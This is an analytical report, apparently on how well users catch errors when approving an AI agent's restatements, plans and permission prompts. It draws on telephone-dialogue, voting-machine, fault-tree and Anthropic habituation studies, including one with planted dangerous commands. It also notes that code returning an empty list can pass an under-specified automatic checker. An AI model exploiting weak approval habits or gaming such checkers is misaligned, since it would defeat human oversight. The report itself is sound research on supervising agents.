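The columns on the right give the false rejection rate, which most studies of checking leave out. It was close to zero for all three, meaning that users almost never objected to a correct value. This lets us calculate how likely a value is to be wrong when users don't correct it. Among the explicit confirmations in the table, 19% of the values were wrong before users responded, and 2.4% of those they left uncorrected were wrong. For implicit confirmations, the share fell only from 29% to 18%.

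The catch rate understates how well the explicit question worked. In most of the 29 cases where users left an error uncorrected, they ignored the question and tried to move the conversation on. They said yes to a wrong value only about 1% of the time. This is about the best case for approval, because the system asked about only one value, which the user had supplied moments earlier.

The errors in the two rows may have differed in ways other than the type of confirmation, because RoomLine chose the type at random in only a fifth of cases. Otherwise it confirmed explicitly when its confidence in the recognized speech was low and implicitly when it was higher. But the gap between 90% and 48% is large, and there is good reason to expect one, because a caller correcting an implicit confirmation has to leave the system's question unanswered and dispute something it assumes. Krahmer and colleagues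 found that callers to two Dutch train timetable systems used 7.1 words on average to respond to a wrong implicit confirmation, compared with 3.4 for a wrong explicit one.

*Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) reproduces a call from someone who wanted to travel from Eindhoven to Reuver. The system asked what day they wanted to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum. The caller repeated the right destination along with a departure time, and the system asked about Utrecht. Two corrections later, it proposed Zutphen. The caller noticed every error but could not get the system to understand any of the corrections. Language models are much better at understanding a correction, but an agent still has to recognize that a reply contains one.

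The Dutch data describe how callers object when they do object, not how often they catch errors, because the researchers excluded 44 of the 487 exchanges, including those in which callers accepted a wrong result. So although 92% of the replies to wrong implicit confirmations contained a correction, this figure doesn't contradict Bohus.

Bohus also found that in 49 of the 118 cases where users didn't correct a wrong implicit confirmation immediately, they corrected the error later in the call. All but two of these later corrections fixed errors that would otherwise have kept them from completing the task. Some errors didn't need correcting. For example, a caller who would take any room on Friday morning could still get a suitable one if RoomLine wrongly recorded that they needed a whiteboard. Users never corrected 14 errors that did matter. People apparently notice more errors than they object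 to, and mainly correct the ones they expect to matter.

This strategy made sense with RoomLine because a caller could correct the system at any time before the reservation. It's riskier with an agent. A user who lets "supplier list" pass, planning to correct it later, may find that the agent has already deleted the records.

The difference between the two kinds of question also applies to written approval. Suppose an agent writes, "I'll remove the duplicates from the supplier list. Would you like a summary by email when I'm done?" A yes answers only the question about email. The name of the list is mentioned but not asked about, like the start time in RoomLine's implicit confirmations. Claude Code's plan dialogue may have a milder version of this problem. Two of its choices approve the plan and differ only in how to proceed, so a user deciding between them is already thinking about the next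 step and doesn't have to answer whether the plan is right. This is a conjecture based on a telephone system, and the dialogue does offer a way to say no.

### Permission prompts and habituation

Permission prompts are closer to restatements in some respects, since an AI agent writes them and the user answers by choosing an option on screen. Users also see many of them, which creates a risk of *habituation*, responding less to something the more often it appears.

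Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the figure alone doesn't establish that. If 1% of commands were bad, users who rejected all of those and 2% of the good ones would still approve about 97%. Anthropic also says that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

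The 39% is the share of plans users rejected, not the share of errors they caught, so it is equally hard to interpret. If 40% of plans were wrong and users caught 90% of those while rejecting 5% of the right ones, they would reject 39% overall. They could also reach 39% by rejecting plans at random. Users may also reject a correct plan because they thought of a better idea while reading it or wanted more detail. The contrast with 3% for permission prompts still suggests that people engage with plans more. Plans are longer and less frequent, they contain more to object to, and asking for another version takes little effort.

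Anthropic's experiment is more informative because the experimenters knew in advance which answer was wrong. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

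This is the figure behind the "less careful users" in the previous section. The fall from 17% to 5% may well be due to habituation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have clicked faster from the start.

The 17% matters more than the fall. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved a dangerous command, so fatigue within the session can't be the main explanation. They may have brought the habit of approving commands from their daily work. They also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and the environment existed only for the study. Some may have read the command without understanding that it was dangerous. That would be a failure of premise 3 instead of premise 4, and it would make the test a poor guide to fault A, where the user knows which list they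 meant. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so the text contained enough information to identify most of them, at least for someone who knows shell commands well.

The figures also call for caution because they come from Anthropic's announcement that it was making auto mode the default, so the company had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The announcement gives no false rejection rate for the testers. Most importantly, the test concerned shell commands. A user has more authority over what an objective should say than a tester has over a command, and usually has far fewer items to read. It is reasonable to expect a higher catch rate for a restatement that appears once at the start of a task, but this experiment did not measure it. The 5% figure is more relevant to an agent that restates every small request.

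Users also respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Anyone who adds more approval steps has to allow for this. A catch rate measured only on people who still see the prompts leaves out those who have turned them off, whose catch rate is zero.

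### Plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the closest study to users approving a restatement of what they want, though it concerns plans. In it, 248 people worked with a language-model agent on six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out with software tools in a simulated environment. The study compared different degrees of user involvement in planning and execution, and measured the outcome and the users' trust.

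He and colleagues studied *calibrated* trust, which means trusting the agent when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. In this report's terms, a user with well-calibrated trust has a high catch rate and a low false rejection rate. Involving users in planning and execution did not produce calibrated trust. The researchers think one reason may be that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong.

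The same study found that agents could perform better after users fixed imperfect plans and errors during execution. This complicates the argument for approval, because it seems that people can repair a fault once they have seen it and still be poor judges of whether a plan as a whole is sound, which is the judgment approval requires.

Users probably miss errors in a plausible restatement because an easier check feels like enough. They can check whether the restatement matches what they want, which means recalling their request and comparing the two, or they can check only whether it makes sense, which requires just the text. "Remove duplicate contacts from the supplier list" makes sense even if the user meant a different list. "Remove duplicate contacts from the holiday calendar" would have failed both checks, so even a careless reader would have stopped. Cardosi similarly notes that controllers,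 like everyone else, tend to hear what they expect to hear.

Detail can make this worse. He and colleagues mention earlier research on the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which an explanation leaves people believing they understand a system better than they do. A tidy eight-step plan could have that effect, though their study didn't test it separately. Better models probably make fewer but more plausible errors. If so, *e* and *c* would both fall, and catch rates measured on older agents would be too high for newer ones. The agents in this study date from before April 2025, and their mistakes may have been easier to spot than those of current agents.

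Users can also make a good plan worse. In a study by He and colleagues, user involvement lowered the quality of plans in some tasks, placed a heavy mental load on users and made them less confident in their decisions. The previous section treated a false rejection as a correct restatement that never gets approved. In practice, a user who rejects a restatement usually changes it, and the agent then acts on the changed version. The careful users in that section wrongly rejected 5% of 800 correct restatements, or 40. If half of their changes introduced an error, they would create 20 new wrong objectives, as many as they had failed to catch. The one-half rate is only an assumption, but the example shows why a study of approval should track what happens after a rejection as well as count rejections.

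The users probably did worse than they would in ordinary use, because they had to compare each plan with a goal the researchers had set. Someone booking a flight for their own trip remembers better what they asked for and has more reason to check. But the callers in the telephone studies were also given their goals, and they did very well when the question was simple.

### What raises the catch rate

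Catch rates in this evidence range from 5%, for permission prompts late in a session, to 90%, for RoomLine. The two settings differ in so many ways that no single factor can explain the gap. The studies give some support to four changes a designer could make.

Asking about fewer things at once is the best-supported way to help users catch errors. When RoomLine asked explicitly about one value, almost nobody said yes to a wrong one. When it mentioned a day and two times before asking about room size, users corrected only a minority of errors. Part of that difference comes from how directly the system asked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of values. The controller who corrected the altimeter setting but missed the speed is a single case, but it illustrates what can go wrong when one answer covers several values.

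Concrete values help if the user has something to compare them with. "10 a.m." is easy to check because the caller has just said a time. A compass heading is just as concrete, but controllers missed more than half of the wrong ones. In the contacts example, a user who doesn't know how many duplicates to expect will learn little from "delete 412 records." "Delete 412 of the 430 contacts on the supplier list" would be much more alarming because it gives the user a total to compare 412 with.

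Asking users for approval less often should also help, though the evidence is indirect. Testers who had seen many prompts caught a smaller share of errors, and rejection rates differed between plans and commands. The rarity of errors is a separate matter, and it does not by itself make people miss most of them. Only about 1% of readbacks are wrong, yet controllers caught at least 60% of the wrong ones in each of Cardosi's studies. But listening for errors is part of a controller's job, and controllers know that an uncorrected altitude error can endanger an aircraft. Most users of an agent are not trained to check for errors and have no duty to do so.

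RoomLine's callers went back to fix the errors that kept them from getting a room, but left errors about the whiteboard uncorrected. They could do this because they could see which errors mattered. In a restatement, the consequence of an error is often invisible. "Supplier list" and "customer list" look equally harmless, and neither phrase shows that one of them leads to the deletion of the wrong records. An agent could add the consequence: "This permanently deletes 412 supplier contacts." That may not be enough, since most people in the testers' experiment approved commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous. A consequence in plain words may work better than a command that the reader has to decode, but the experiment didn't compare the two.

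Together, these changes would turn the four-field restatement into something closer to RoomLine's explicit question: "I'm about to permanently delete 412 of the 430 contacts on the supplier list. Is that the right list?" A user would have to be very inattentive to say yes to that by mistake. But the agent has to choose which item to ask about without knowing which one is wrong. RoomLine relied mostly on its confidence in what it had heard. That wouldn't help an agent that has confidently misread the request, so it would do better to ask about whatever would be hardest to undo. The remaining items would stay in the longer text, where users are probably less likely to catch errors.

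## What the restatement leaves out

In fault C, the restatement doesn't specify which of two duplicate records to keep, and a customer's opt-out from marketing mail is lost as a result. The user could reread the restatement, agree with every sentence, and still miss the omission.

A user can catch fault A by comparing the word "supplier" on the screen with the customer list they had in mind. With fault C, the screen shows nothing to compare, so the user would have to realize unprompted that two records for one customer can differ, that the agent must therefore choose between them, that the records hold the opt-outs, and that the newer record may lack one. A marketing manager could know all of these facts and still not connect them before clicking yes. Reading the text more carefully helps only if the user also thinks about what it omits.

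### Four kinds of omission

Some omissions are easier to find than others, depending on where the user could find the missing item.

| Omission | In the contacts example | What the user needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped requirement | The request says "before Friday's newsletter", but the restatement gives no deadline | The original request |
| Unwritten requirement | Customers who opted out must stay opted out | The thought that this job could affect opt-outs |
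| Unreported choice | The agent has decided to keep the newest record | A reason to suspect that there was a choice |
| Missing field | The restatement has no assumptions section, so the nightly backup never comes up | Knowledge of which fields to expect |

A dropped requirement is the easiest omission to find, because the user wrote it down and can compare the request with the restatement. Software could do much of that comparison too.

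An unwritten requirement is something the user would call obvious if anyone mentioned it. People leave these requirements out of requests because they expect a sensible helper to know them, and a capable agent often does. But an agent that will protect the opt-outs without saying so can write the same restatement as one that has never considered them, so the user can't tell which one they are approving.

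An unreported choice occurs when the agent picks one of two or more ways to do the job and doesn't tell the user. The user may not know there was a decision to make, so this is probably the hardest kind of omission to catch by reading, but the agent could prevent it by stating the choice in one sentence. Fault C combines an unreported choice (keep the newest record) with an unwritten requirement (opt-outs must survive), and a sentence stating either one would probably have exposed the problem.

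When a restatement omits a field, the user sees nothing that would have gone in it. A user who sees four fields every day may notice when there are only three, but someone new to the tool has no reason to expect a fourth. A fixed template keeps every field in place, though the agent may still write the wrong things under a heading.

### Missing branches in a fault tree

The best-known experiments on this problem, reported in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), tested whether people notice when a fault tree is incomplete. A *fault tree* is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to judge how safe a system is. The tree in the experiments showed why a car might fail to start, with six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems.

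One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. All estimated how many of every 100 failures to start belonged to each branch they could see, including "all other problems". The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

Someone who noticed the gap should have counted the missing causes under "other". If people with the full tree blamed the starting system, ignition and mischief for 39% of failures, people who didn't see those branches should have added 39 percentage points to "other". *Facts vs. Fears*, a later chapter by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), reports these results again, along with those of a group of professional mechanics.

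| Who judged | Branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, "other" should have gained 39 points but gained only 6. The other 33 points went to the branches still visible. The battery's share, for example, grew from 26% to 43%, although nothing about batteries had changed.

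Expertise seems to help people allow for missing branches, but not fully. The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with about 16% for the students who saw the same pruned tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh given those figures. The groups of mechanics were small, with 13 people for the full tree and 16 for the pruned one, so the difference could be chance. But a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased than people who knew less, though they still adjusted too little for missing branches.

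In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures of all kinds less likely. If the same holds for agents, a restatement that leaves out a risk could both hide that risk and make the whole task look safer.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, which are roughly that people fail to think of causes the tree doesn't show (availability), are unsure which category a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Ambiguity would make the result less worrying, because a person who files a bad starter connection under "battery" hasn't forgotten it. People may also start by dividing the total evenly among the listed categories and then adjust too little. An even split gives each category about 14% when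 there are seven and 25% when there are four, so the number of categories could explain some of the pattern.

For a restatement, credibility may matter most. When an agent has just read the whole customer database, a neat list of constraints from it looks complete. Adding "this list may not be complete" would probably not help much, because the students and mechanics had a similar warning and a line for other problems, and still adjusted too little.

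The experiments don't directly show how often users would catch a misunderstanding. Participants didn't have to approve anything, and the measure was an average of estimated percentages, so it doesn't show how many people could have named the missing branches if asked. They also weren't trying to start a real car. A user with a real customer list has more reason to think about what could go wrong, but has usually spent less time thinking about it than a mechanic has spent thinking about engines.

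### Voters checking their own ballots

Reviewing a ballot is closer to approving an agent's restatement. Many electronic voting machines show voters a list of their choices and ask them to confirm it. Voters made those choices minutes earlier, so they can judge the list better than a user can judge a description of software commands.

In *The Usability of Electronic Voting Machines and How Votes Can Be Changed*, Everett (2007) recruited members of the public in Houston for a mock election with 27 races. For 53 of them, the machine secretly removed or added two or eight whole races on the final review screen. Everett then told them about the changes in a questionnaire and asked whether they had noticed.

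Only 17 of the 53 voters (32%) said they had noticed the changes. Of those with missing races, 33% noticed, compared with 31% of those who saw races they had never voted in. The rate was 32% whether the machine had changed two races or eight, even though eight races are almost a third of the ballot.

Voters noticed missing races about as often as extra ones, even though only the extra ones appear on the screen. This finding counts against the claim that omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements. Everett also ran a study in which the machine changed voters' selections. *Now Do Voters Notice Review Screen Anomalies?* reports that 37% of voters noticed those changes, slightly more than the 32% in the other study, but the two studies used different groups of people.

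The most likely explanation is that most voters hardly looked at the screen. Those who missed the changes mostly spent little time on it, and someone who doesn't read a list is as likely to miss an added line as a removed one. The comparison between additions and removals also involved only 26 and 27 people, too few to rule out a sizable difference. The voter had already seen the missing race and made a choice in it, so its removal resembles a dropped requirement, which is the easiest kind of omission to find. No ballot study tests anything like the opt-out, which the user never mentioned.

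Although most participants missed the changes, 97% said a review screen was useful, and 85% said it made them confident that the machine would count their vote correctly. A confirmation step can therefore reassure people even when they catch few errors. A company that asks users whether they like approving restatements would learn little about how many omissions they find.

These rates may overstate how many people would have objected in a real election, since it is easier to say "yes, I noticed" after someone has described the change. There is also no proper false rejection rate, because the questionnaire for the control group, whose review screens were correct, didn't ask about changes. However, none of that group reported a problem to the experimenters.

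### Looking and knowing what to look for

In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues studied machines that print a paper ballot for the voter to check and feed into a scanner. They set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, using real voting machines that they had modified to change one race on each of the 241 participants' ballots. An observer recorded whether each person examined the printout for at least two seconds, and the researchers counted how many told a poll worker that something was wrong.

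The researchers also tried several ways to get people to check their ballots. Some participants saw a sign above the scanner, and others heard a reminder from a poll worker, either before voting or after the ballot was printed. Two groups also received a *slate*, a list of candidates to vote for, which they could hold next to the ballot.

| What the voter got | Voters | Examined the ballot | Told a poll worker |
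|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 91 | 39.7% | 6.6% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Reminder before voting | 30 | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| After printing: the paper is the official record | 25 | 92.0% | 16.0% |
| After printing: have you reviewed each selection? | 31 | 38.7% | 12.9% |
| Slate, and told that the paper is the official record | 13 | 100% | 38.5% |
| Slate, and asked about each selection | 21 | 95.2% | 85.7% |

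The sign didn't help, and 11 of the 30 people in that group never noticed it. Reminding people before they voted didn't help significantly either. A reminder at the scanner, when they had the ballot in their hands, worked better.

The fourth row is the most instructive for agents. Telling people that the paper was the official record got 23 of 25 to look at it, more than twice the usual share, but only four reported the error. That is about one report for every six people who looked, the same ratio as among voters who got no reminder. The reminder made people look without making those who looked any better at finding the mistake. (Two seconds is a generous definition of examining a ballot, so some of the extra looking may have been a polite glance.)

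Of the 21 people given a slate and asked a direct question, 20 looked at their ballots and 18 reported the error. The slate gave them something to compare the ballot with, as the word "customer" in the user's mind does for fault A, so they didn't have to remember 13 choices. Eight of the 34 people with slates departed from the list in at least some of their votes. Only one of those eight found the error, compared with 73% of those who followed the slate. Eight people is a very small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because a slate doesn't help people check votes that differ from it.

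Everett found the same thing. Of the voters who had a slate, 52% noticed the added or missing races, compared with 12% of those who made their own choices. Memory may not explain all of the gap in either study, because people following a slate may see matching it as their task and check more carefully than they would with their own votes. Still, both studies suggest that the lower figures are the better guide to ordinary approval, where people check against what they remember wanting.

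Some people also seem to stay silent because they doubt their own memory. Of the 44 people in the library study who reported a discrepancy in the exit survey, five thought they might have caused it themselves. One didn't remember voting for a member of Congress but conceded that they "very well may have". If an agent's restatement leaves out a deadline, users might similarly decide that they probably never asked for one.

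Voters noticed changes to important races more often. Among those given no extra help, 5 of the 37 people (14%) whose ballot had a change in one of the first five races, such as governor or US senator, mentioned it in the survey, compared with 2 of the other 54 (4%). Focusing on the important items is a sensible use of limited attention, but it works only when people know in advance which items matter. Users may dismiss the rule for choosing between two duplicate records as a minor technicality if they don't realize it could discard someone's opt-out.

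A user can check the restatement against the original request to find dropped requirements, much as a voter can check a ballot against a slate. The request doesn't help them catch missing requirements they never wrote down, or choices the agent made later. For fault C, the user's chance of noticing the error is closer to the 12% than to the 52%, and possibly lower than both, since the voters at least had choices to remember.

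Users may catch more errors in an agent's restatement than voters catch on a ballot. The restatement is shorter, and users know that an agent interprets their words, whereas voters may reasonably assume that a machine copies their choices. Users also get more practice than people who vote every two years, although repetition can make them less attentive.

### Is a blank easier to see than a missing line?

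An agent can omit the assumptions field or print the heading with "none" beneath it. The second version should be easier to question because the user can see where an assumption might have gone, though the ballot studies give this idea only limited support.

In one of Bernhard and colleagues' experiments, the voting machine altered ballots only by removing votes. The printed ballots showed "NO SELECTION" for any blank race, so anyone who read that line could see that the vote was missing. Two of 29 voters reported the problem to a poll worker, and three mentioned it in the survey. These rates were not significantly better than in the groups where the machine could also switch a vote to another candidate.

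People may not notice a blank because blanks often look normal. Outside the slate groups, more than a third of the participants in that study left at least one race blank themselves. "Assumptions: none" could look just as ordinary, especially if the agent writes it most days and is usually right.

Byrne reports a follow-up to Everett's work in which the review screen highlighted blank races in bright red-orange and showed party labels next to the candidates. The instructions also warned voters, both before the review screen and on it, to check its accuracy. This time 50% noticed the changes (95% confidence interval 40% to 60%). Detection varied with the kind of change (p = .02), though Byrne's slides don't show which kind was easier to catch. Because the follow-up changed the color, labels and instructions together, the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

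None of these studies compares a blank with a missing line under the same conditions. On this evidence, a plain blank isn't enough, and a highlighted blank with an instruction to check might help, although half the voters still missed the changes.

### Models and experts leave things out too

Users' frequent failure to catch omissions would matter less if agents rarely left out anything important. Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how often agents do so in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract requirements from informal descriptions of three jobs involving robots and people, such as delivering coffee, and compared its lists with reference lists they had written by hand.

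The model produced 55 requirements. Of these, 24 fully matched the reference lists and 21 partly matched, so about 82% were at least roughly right. But the model missed 28 of the 71 requirements on the reference lists (39%). A person checking the model's list line by line would have agreed with most of it and seen no sign that those 28 requirements were missing.

The model usually got the main sequence of tasks right but tended to miss conditions that prevent endless loops, guarantees that the job finishes, and ways to detect failure. In the worst scenario it missed 15 of 26 requirements, including limits on the robot's battery charge and on human fatigue, though it had included such limits in the other two scenarios. Such inconsistency makes omissions harder to catch, because a user who has seen the agent handle something twice will probably assume it has done so again.

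These figures come from three scenarios and one model, which also judged, under separate instructions, which requirements matched. The reference lists contain what the researchers thought worth writing down, so an unmatched item isn't always a serious gap. The result shows that a list can be mostly right and still far from complete, but 39% isn't a good estimate of how much a current agent leaves out of a restatement about a customer list.

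Experts have the same problem. Slovic and colleagues mention that the DC-10 airliner failed on several early flights because its designers hadn't realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. The designers knew about both the compartment and the controls but had missed how one could affect the other, much as the marketing manager knows about duplicates and opt-outs without connecting them.

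Even a precise specification can omit half of what its author means. Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the elements two lists share, and an agent asks them to approve this specification: "Every element of the result is in both lists." That sounds like a definition of common elements. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the function should return [2, 3].

| Result | Does it satisfy the specification? | Is it right? |
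|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | Yes | Yes |
| [2] | Yes | No |
| [ ] (the empty list) | Yes | No |
| [1, 2, 3] | No, because 1 is only in the first list | No |

The empty list passes because it has no element that could break the rule. A program that returns an empty list every time, whatever the input, would therefore satisfy the specification completely. In symbols, with A and B as the two lists and R as the result, the specification says

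x ∈ R ⇒ (x ∈ A and x ∈ B)

and leaves out the converse,

(x ∈ A and x ∈ B) ⇒ x ∈ R

or in words, "every element in both lists is in the result." With both halves, [2] and the empty list fail.

A reviewer can easily miss this, because the sentence fits the answer they have in mind, [2, 3]. They would find the gap only by looking for a *wrong* answer that also fits, and few people read that way unless they have learned to. In the contacts example, "Keep one record from each set of duplicates" fits what the user wants, but it also fits a list that has lost every older opt-out.

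### Which omissions are harmless

Anyone who looks for wrong results that satisfy the text will quickly find absurd ones. The contacts restatement doesn't forbid the agent from deleting every customer who has no duplicate, or from emailing the list to a competitor. Even the repaired specification for common elements allows [2, 3, 3, 2], since neither half restricts order or repetition. No restatement can rule out every wrong result, and trying to do so would make it too long to read.

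Most of these gaps are harmless because no plausible agent would fill them badly. An agent that knows what "remove duplicates" means won't delete customers who appear only once. The empty list in the programming example is riskier if an automatic checker accepts anything that meets the specification, because a program can then pass without doing the job. So the danger of a gap depends on who or what fills it, as well as on the wording of the restatement.

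A gap is also harmless if the user would accept every likely way of filling it. If two records are exact copies, it doesn't matter which one the agent keeps. Most users won't care whether the finished list is in alphabetical order or in order of signup, and those who do can sort it again in a few seconds. How easily the user can see and undo an effect matters as much as how likely it is. A missing opt-out is hard to notice because the list looks fine without it, and the user can't take back a newsletter after it is sent.

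Before leaving a choice out of the restatement, an agent could check whether a different choice would change the result and, if so, whether there is a realistic chance that the user would mind and not find out in time. By this test, the agent can leave out the alphabetical order, but it should mention that it keeps the newest record whenever the records in a group differ on marketing mail.

The weakness of this test is that the agent applies it using its own idea of what the user minds. An agent that had thought of opt-outs would probably have protected them already. The agent can partly overcome this by looking at the data before it asks for approval, as coding agents in plan mode can already do with files. Suppose it compares the 412 records it plans to delete with the ones it plans to keep, and finds that nine contain an opt-out that the surviving record lacks, while the other 403 contain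 nothing that would be lost. It can then tell that deleting those nine would lose information, even if it didn't know in advance that opt-outs matter.

The restatement can then include one more sentence: "For nine customers, the record I would delete has a marketing opt-out and the one I would keep does not." The user no longer has to think of opt-outs unprompted, and most marketing managers would know at once what to do about those nine. But the comparison covers only what is in the records. If the company keeps its opt-outs in a separate system that refers to customers by record number, deleting the older record could break the link without any difference showing up in the customer list.

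## Words the user and the agent read differently

In fault B, the user and the agent agree on the wording of the task but interpret it differently. When the user approves "remove duplicate contacts", they mean records for the same person, while the agent means records with the same email address.

In a double reading like this one, the restatement covers the point, but only the user's reading of it matches what the user wants. In fault A, by contrast, the user and the agent read "supplier list" the same way, and it is wrong. In fault C, the restatement doesn't address opt-outs.

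A double reading can be hard to tell apart from an omission. Fault B could count as either, since the restatement doesn't define "duplicate". In practice, they differ in what the user believes after approving the restatement. A user who never thought of opt-outs has no view about them, and asking "Is anything missing?" might bring them to mind. The same question is unlikely to help a user who has approved "remove duplicate contacts", because that user thinks the matter is settled.

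Careful reading doesn't help much either. To check a restatement, users compare what the words mean to them with what they want. This comparison leaves out how the agent reads the words, so users are as likely to accept a phrase from an agent that misreads it as from one that reads it correctly. For this kind of error, the catch rate therefore equals the false rejection rate, and a user's approval is no evidence that the agent read the phrase correctly.

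### Two ways to remove duplicates

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, discusses an even shorter request, "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person would expect [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number. Another would expect [1, 3, 4], which drops 2 entirely because it appears more than once. A language model typically implements the first reading. Lahiri says a human developer would settle the question through conversation and knowledge of the field, while a model relies on statistical patterns in its training data.

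The first reading keeps one copy of every number in the original list, and the second keeps only the numbers that appear exactly once. The results therefore differ only in the numbers that appear more than once. A user who tries the program on a list without repeats will see no difference between the readings, but they give different results on every list that has duplicates.

An agent could restate the request in several ways before writing the program.

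| What the agent writes | Fits [1, 2, 3, 4]? | Fits [1, 3, 4]? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates from the list | Yes | Yes |
| Return a list in which no number appears twice | Yes | Yes |
| Keep one copy of every number | Yes | No |
| Keep only the numbers that appeared exactly once | No | Yes |

The first sentence repeats the user's words, so anyone who made the request would agree with it. The second describes something both results have in common, but it is easy to mistake for a clarification because it is longer and sounds more exact. Only the last two would lead a user with the other reading to object. A paraphrase can reveal a double reading only if it replaces the ambiguous term with something specific enough to be wrong under one of the readings. Extra detail about something else, such as the length of the list, doesn't help.

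The user and the agent also have to understand the new wording the same way, or the misunderstanding just moves to another word. "Keep one record per customer" looks more specific than "remove duplicates", but an agent that identifies customers by email address will still treat two records with the same address as duplicates.

In the contacts request, "duplicate" is ambiguous in two ways. The agent has to decide what makes two records the same and what to do with a group of matching records. Suppose the list has five records: one with Ana's work address, one with her home address, two identical records for Ben, and one for Chloe.

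| | Keep one record from each group | Delete the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | Ana, Ben, Chloe (3 records) | Chloe (1 record) |
| Same email address | Ana at work, Ana at home, Ben, Chloe (4 records) | Ana at work, Ana at home, Chloe (3 records) |

The constraint in the agent's restatement, "Keep one record from each set of duplicates", is useful because it rules out the right-hand column, and nobody wants Ben to vanish from the list. But it may also make fault B harder to notice, since the user has just read what happens to duplicates and may feel that this explains what "duplicates" means. Giving the number of remaining records wouldn't always help, since two of the four readings leave three records and only one of those is what the user wants.

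### What counts as being understood

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that people in conversation try only to reach the point where both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. They call this the *grounding criterion*. How much evidence of understanding is enough depends on what the two people are doing, and they can disagree about it. A father teaching his five-year-old a game may go on testing him long after the boy thinks he understands. An agent about to delete records has reason to demand just as much evidence that it has understood the request, even if the user thinks the request was perfectly clear.

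Clark and Brennan also distinguish hearing someone's words correctly from understanding what the person meant. Repeating the words proves only that they were heard correctly. That is enough for something like a telephone number, where only the digits matter. In a study of calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the number they had just heard more than 70% of the time.

When it matters who or what a speaker means, listeners often check by describing the person or thing differently. In one recorded conversation, a speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park" and the listener asks whether that means Joe Wright. If the listener had the wrong person in mind, the question would have exposed the mistake, because it added a name the speaker hadn't used. Repeating the exact words is enough to confirm a telephone number, but an agent that repeats "remove duplicate contacts"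 doesn't show the user what it takes "duplicate" to mean.

A user's yes is limited evidence that they have understood the agent. Clark and Brennan class words like "yeah" and "uh huh" as acknowledgments. People who use them pass up a chance to question what they have heard, which implies that they *think* they have understood. This is positive evidence, and better than silence, but someone who has misunderstood without realizing it will also say "yeah".

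A reply that continues the conversation is often better evidence, because it can show how the person understood the previous remark. Clark and Brennan borrow an example from the Marx Brothers. Groucho introduces Chico to someone with "I want you to meet Mr. Jones", and Chico asks where he should meet him. The question shows Groucho that Chico has taken "meet" in the wrong sense, which a simple "yes" would not have done.

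After a user approves a restatement, the agent starts the work, so the user may discover how the agent read "duplicate" only from the finished list, or from a customer who complains about getting two newsletters. Chico's mistake takes a few seconds to correct, but mistaken deletions can be much harder to put right.

Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimize the total work both sides put into reaching an understanding, which explains why people don't define every term in advance. Repeating the request and clicking yes takes almost no work, and it is adequate for most words because the obvious reading is the right one. But neither side knows in advance which words are the exceptions.

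### Judging whether you got through

A user who approves an echo of their own request is in effect judging that the agent has understood them. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested how well speakers judge whether a human listener has understood them. According to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, they gave 40 pairs of people 16 ambiguous sentences, 12 with ambiguous grammar and four with an ambiguous word. One was "Angela killed the man with the gun", where either Angela or the man could have had the gun. The speaker read each sentence aloud while trying to convey one particular meaning, then turned away so as not to see the listener's expression. The listener guessed the meaning, and the speaker estimated whether the listener had guessed correctly.

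Speakers thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, but listeners understood only 61% of the sentences. The newspaper also reports that when speakers thought they had succeeded, they were wrong 46% of the time. Given the other two figures, listeners would then have understood 79% of the sentences speakers were doubtful about but only 54% of the ones they were confident about. It seems more likely that 46% is the share of misunderstood sentences that speakers thought listeners had understood.

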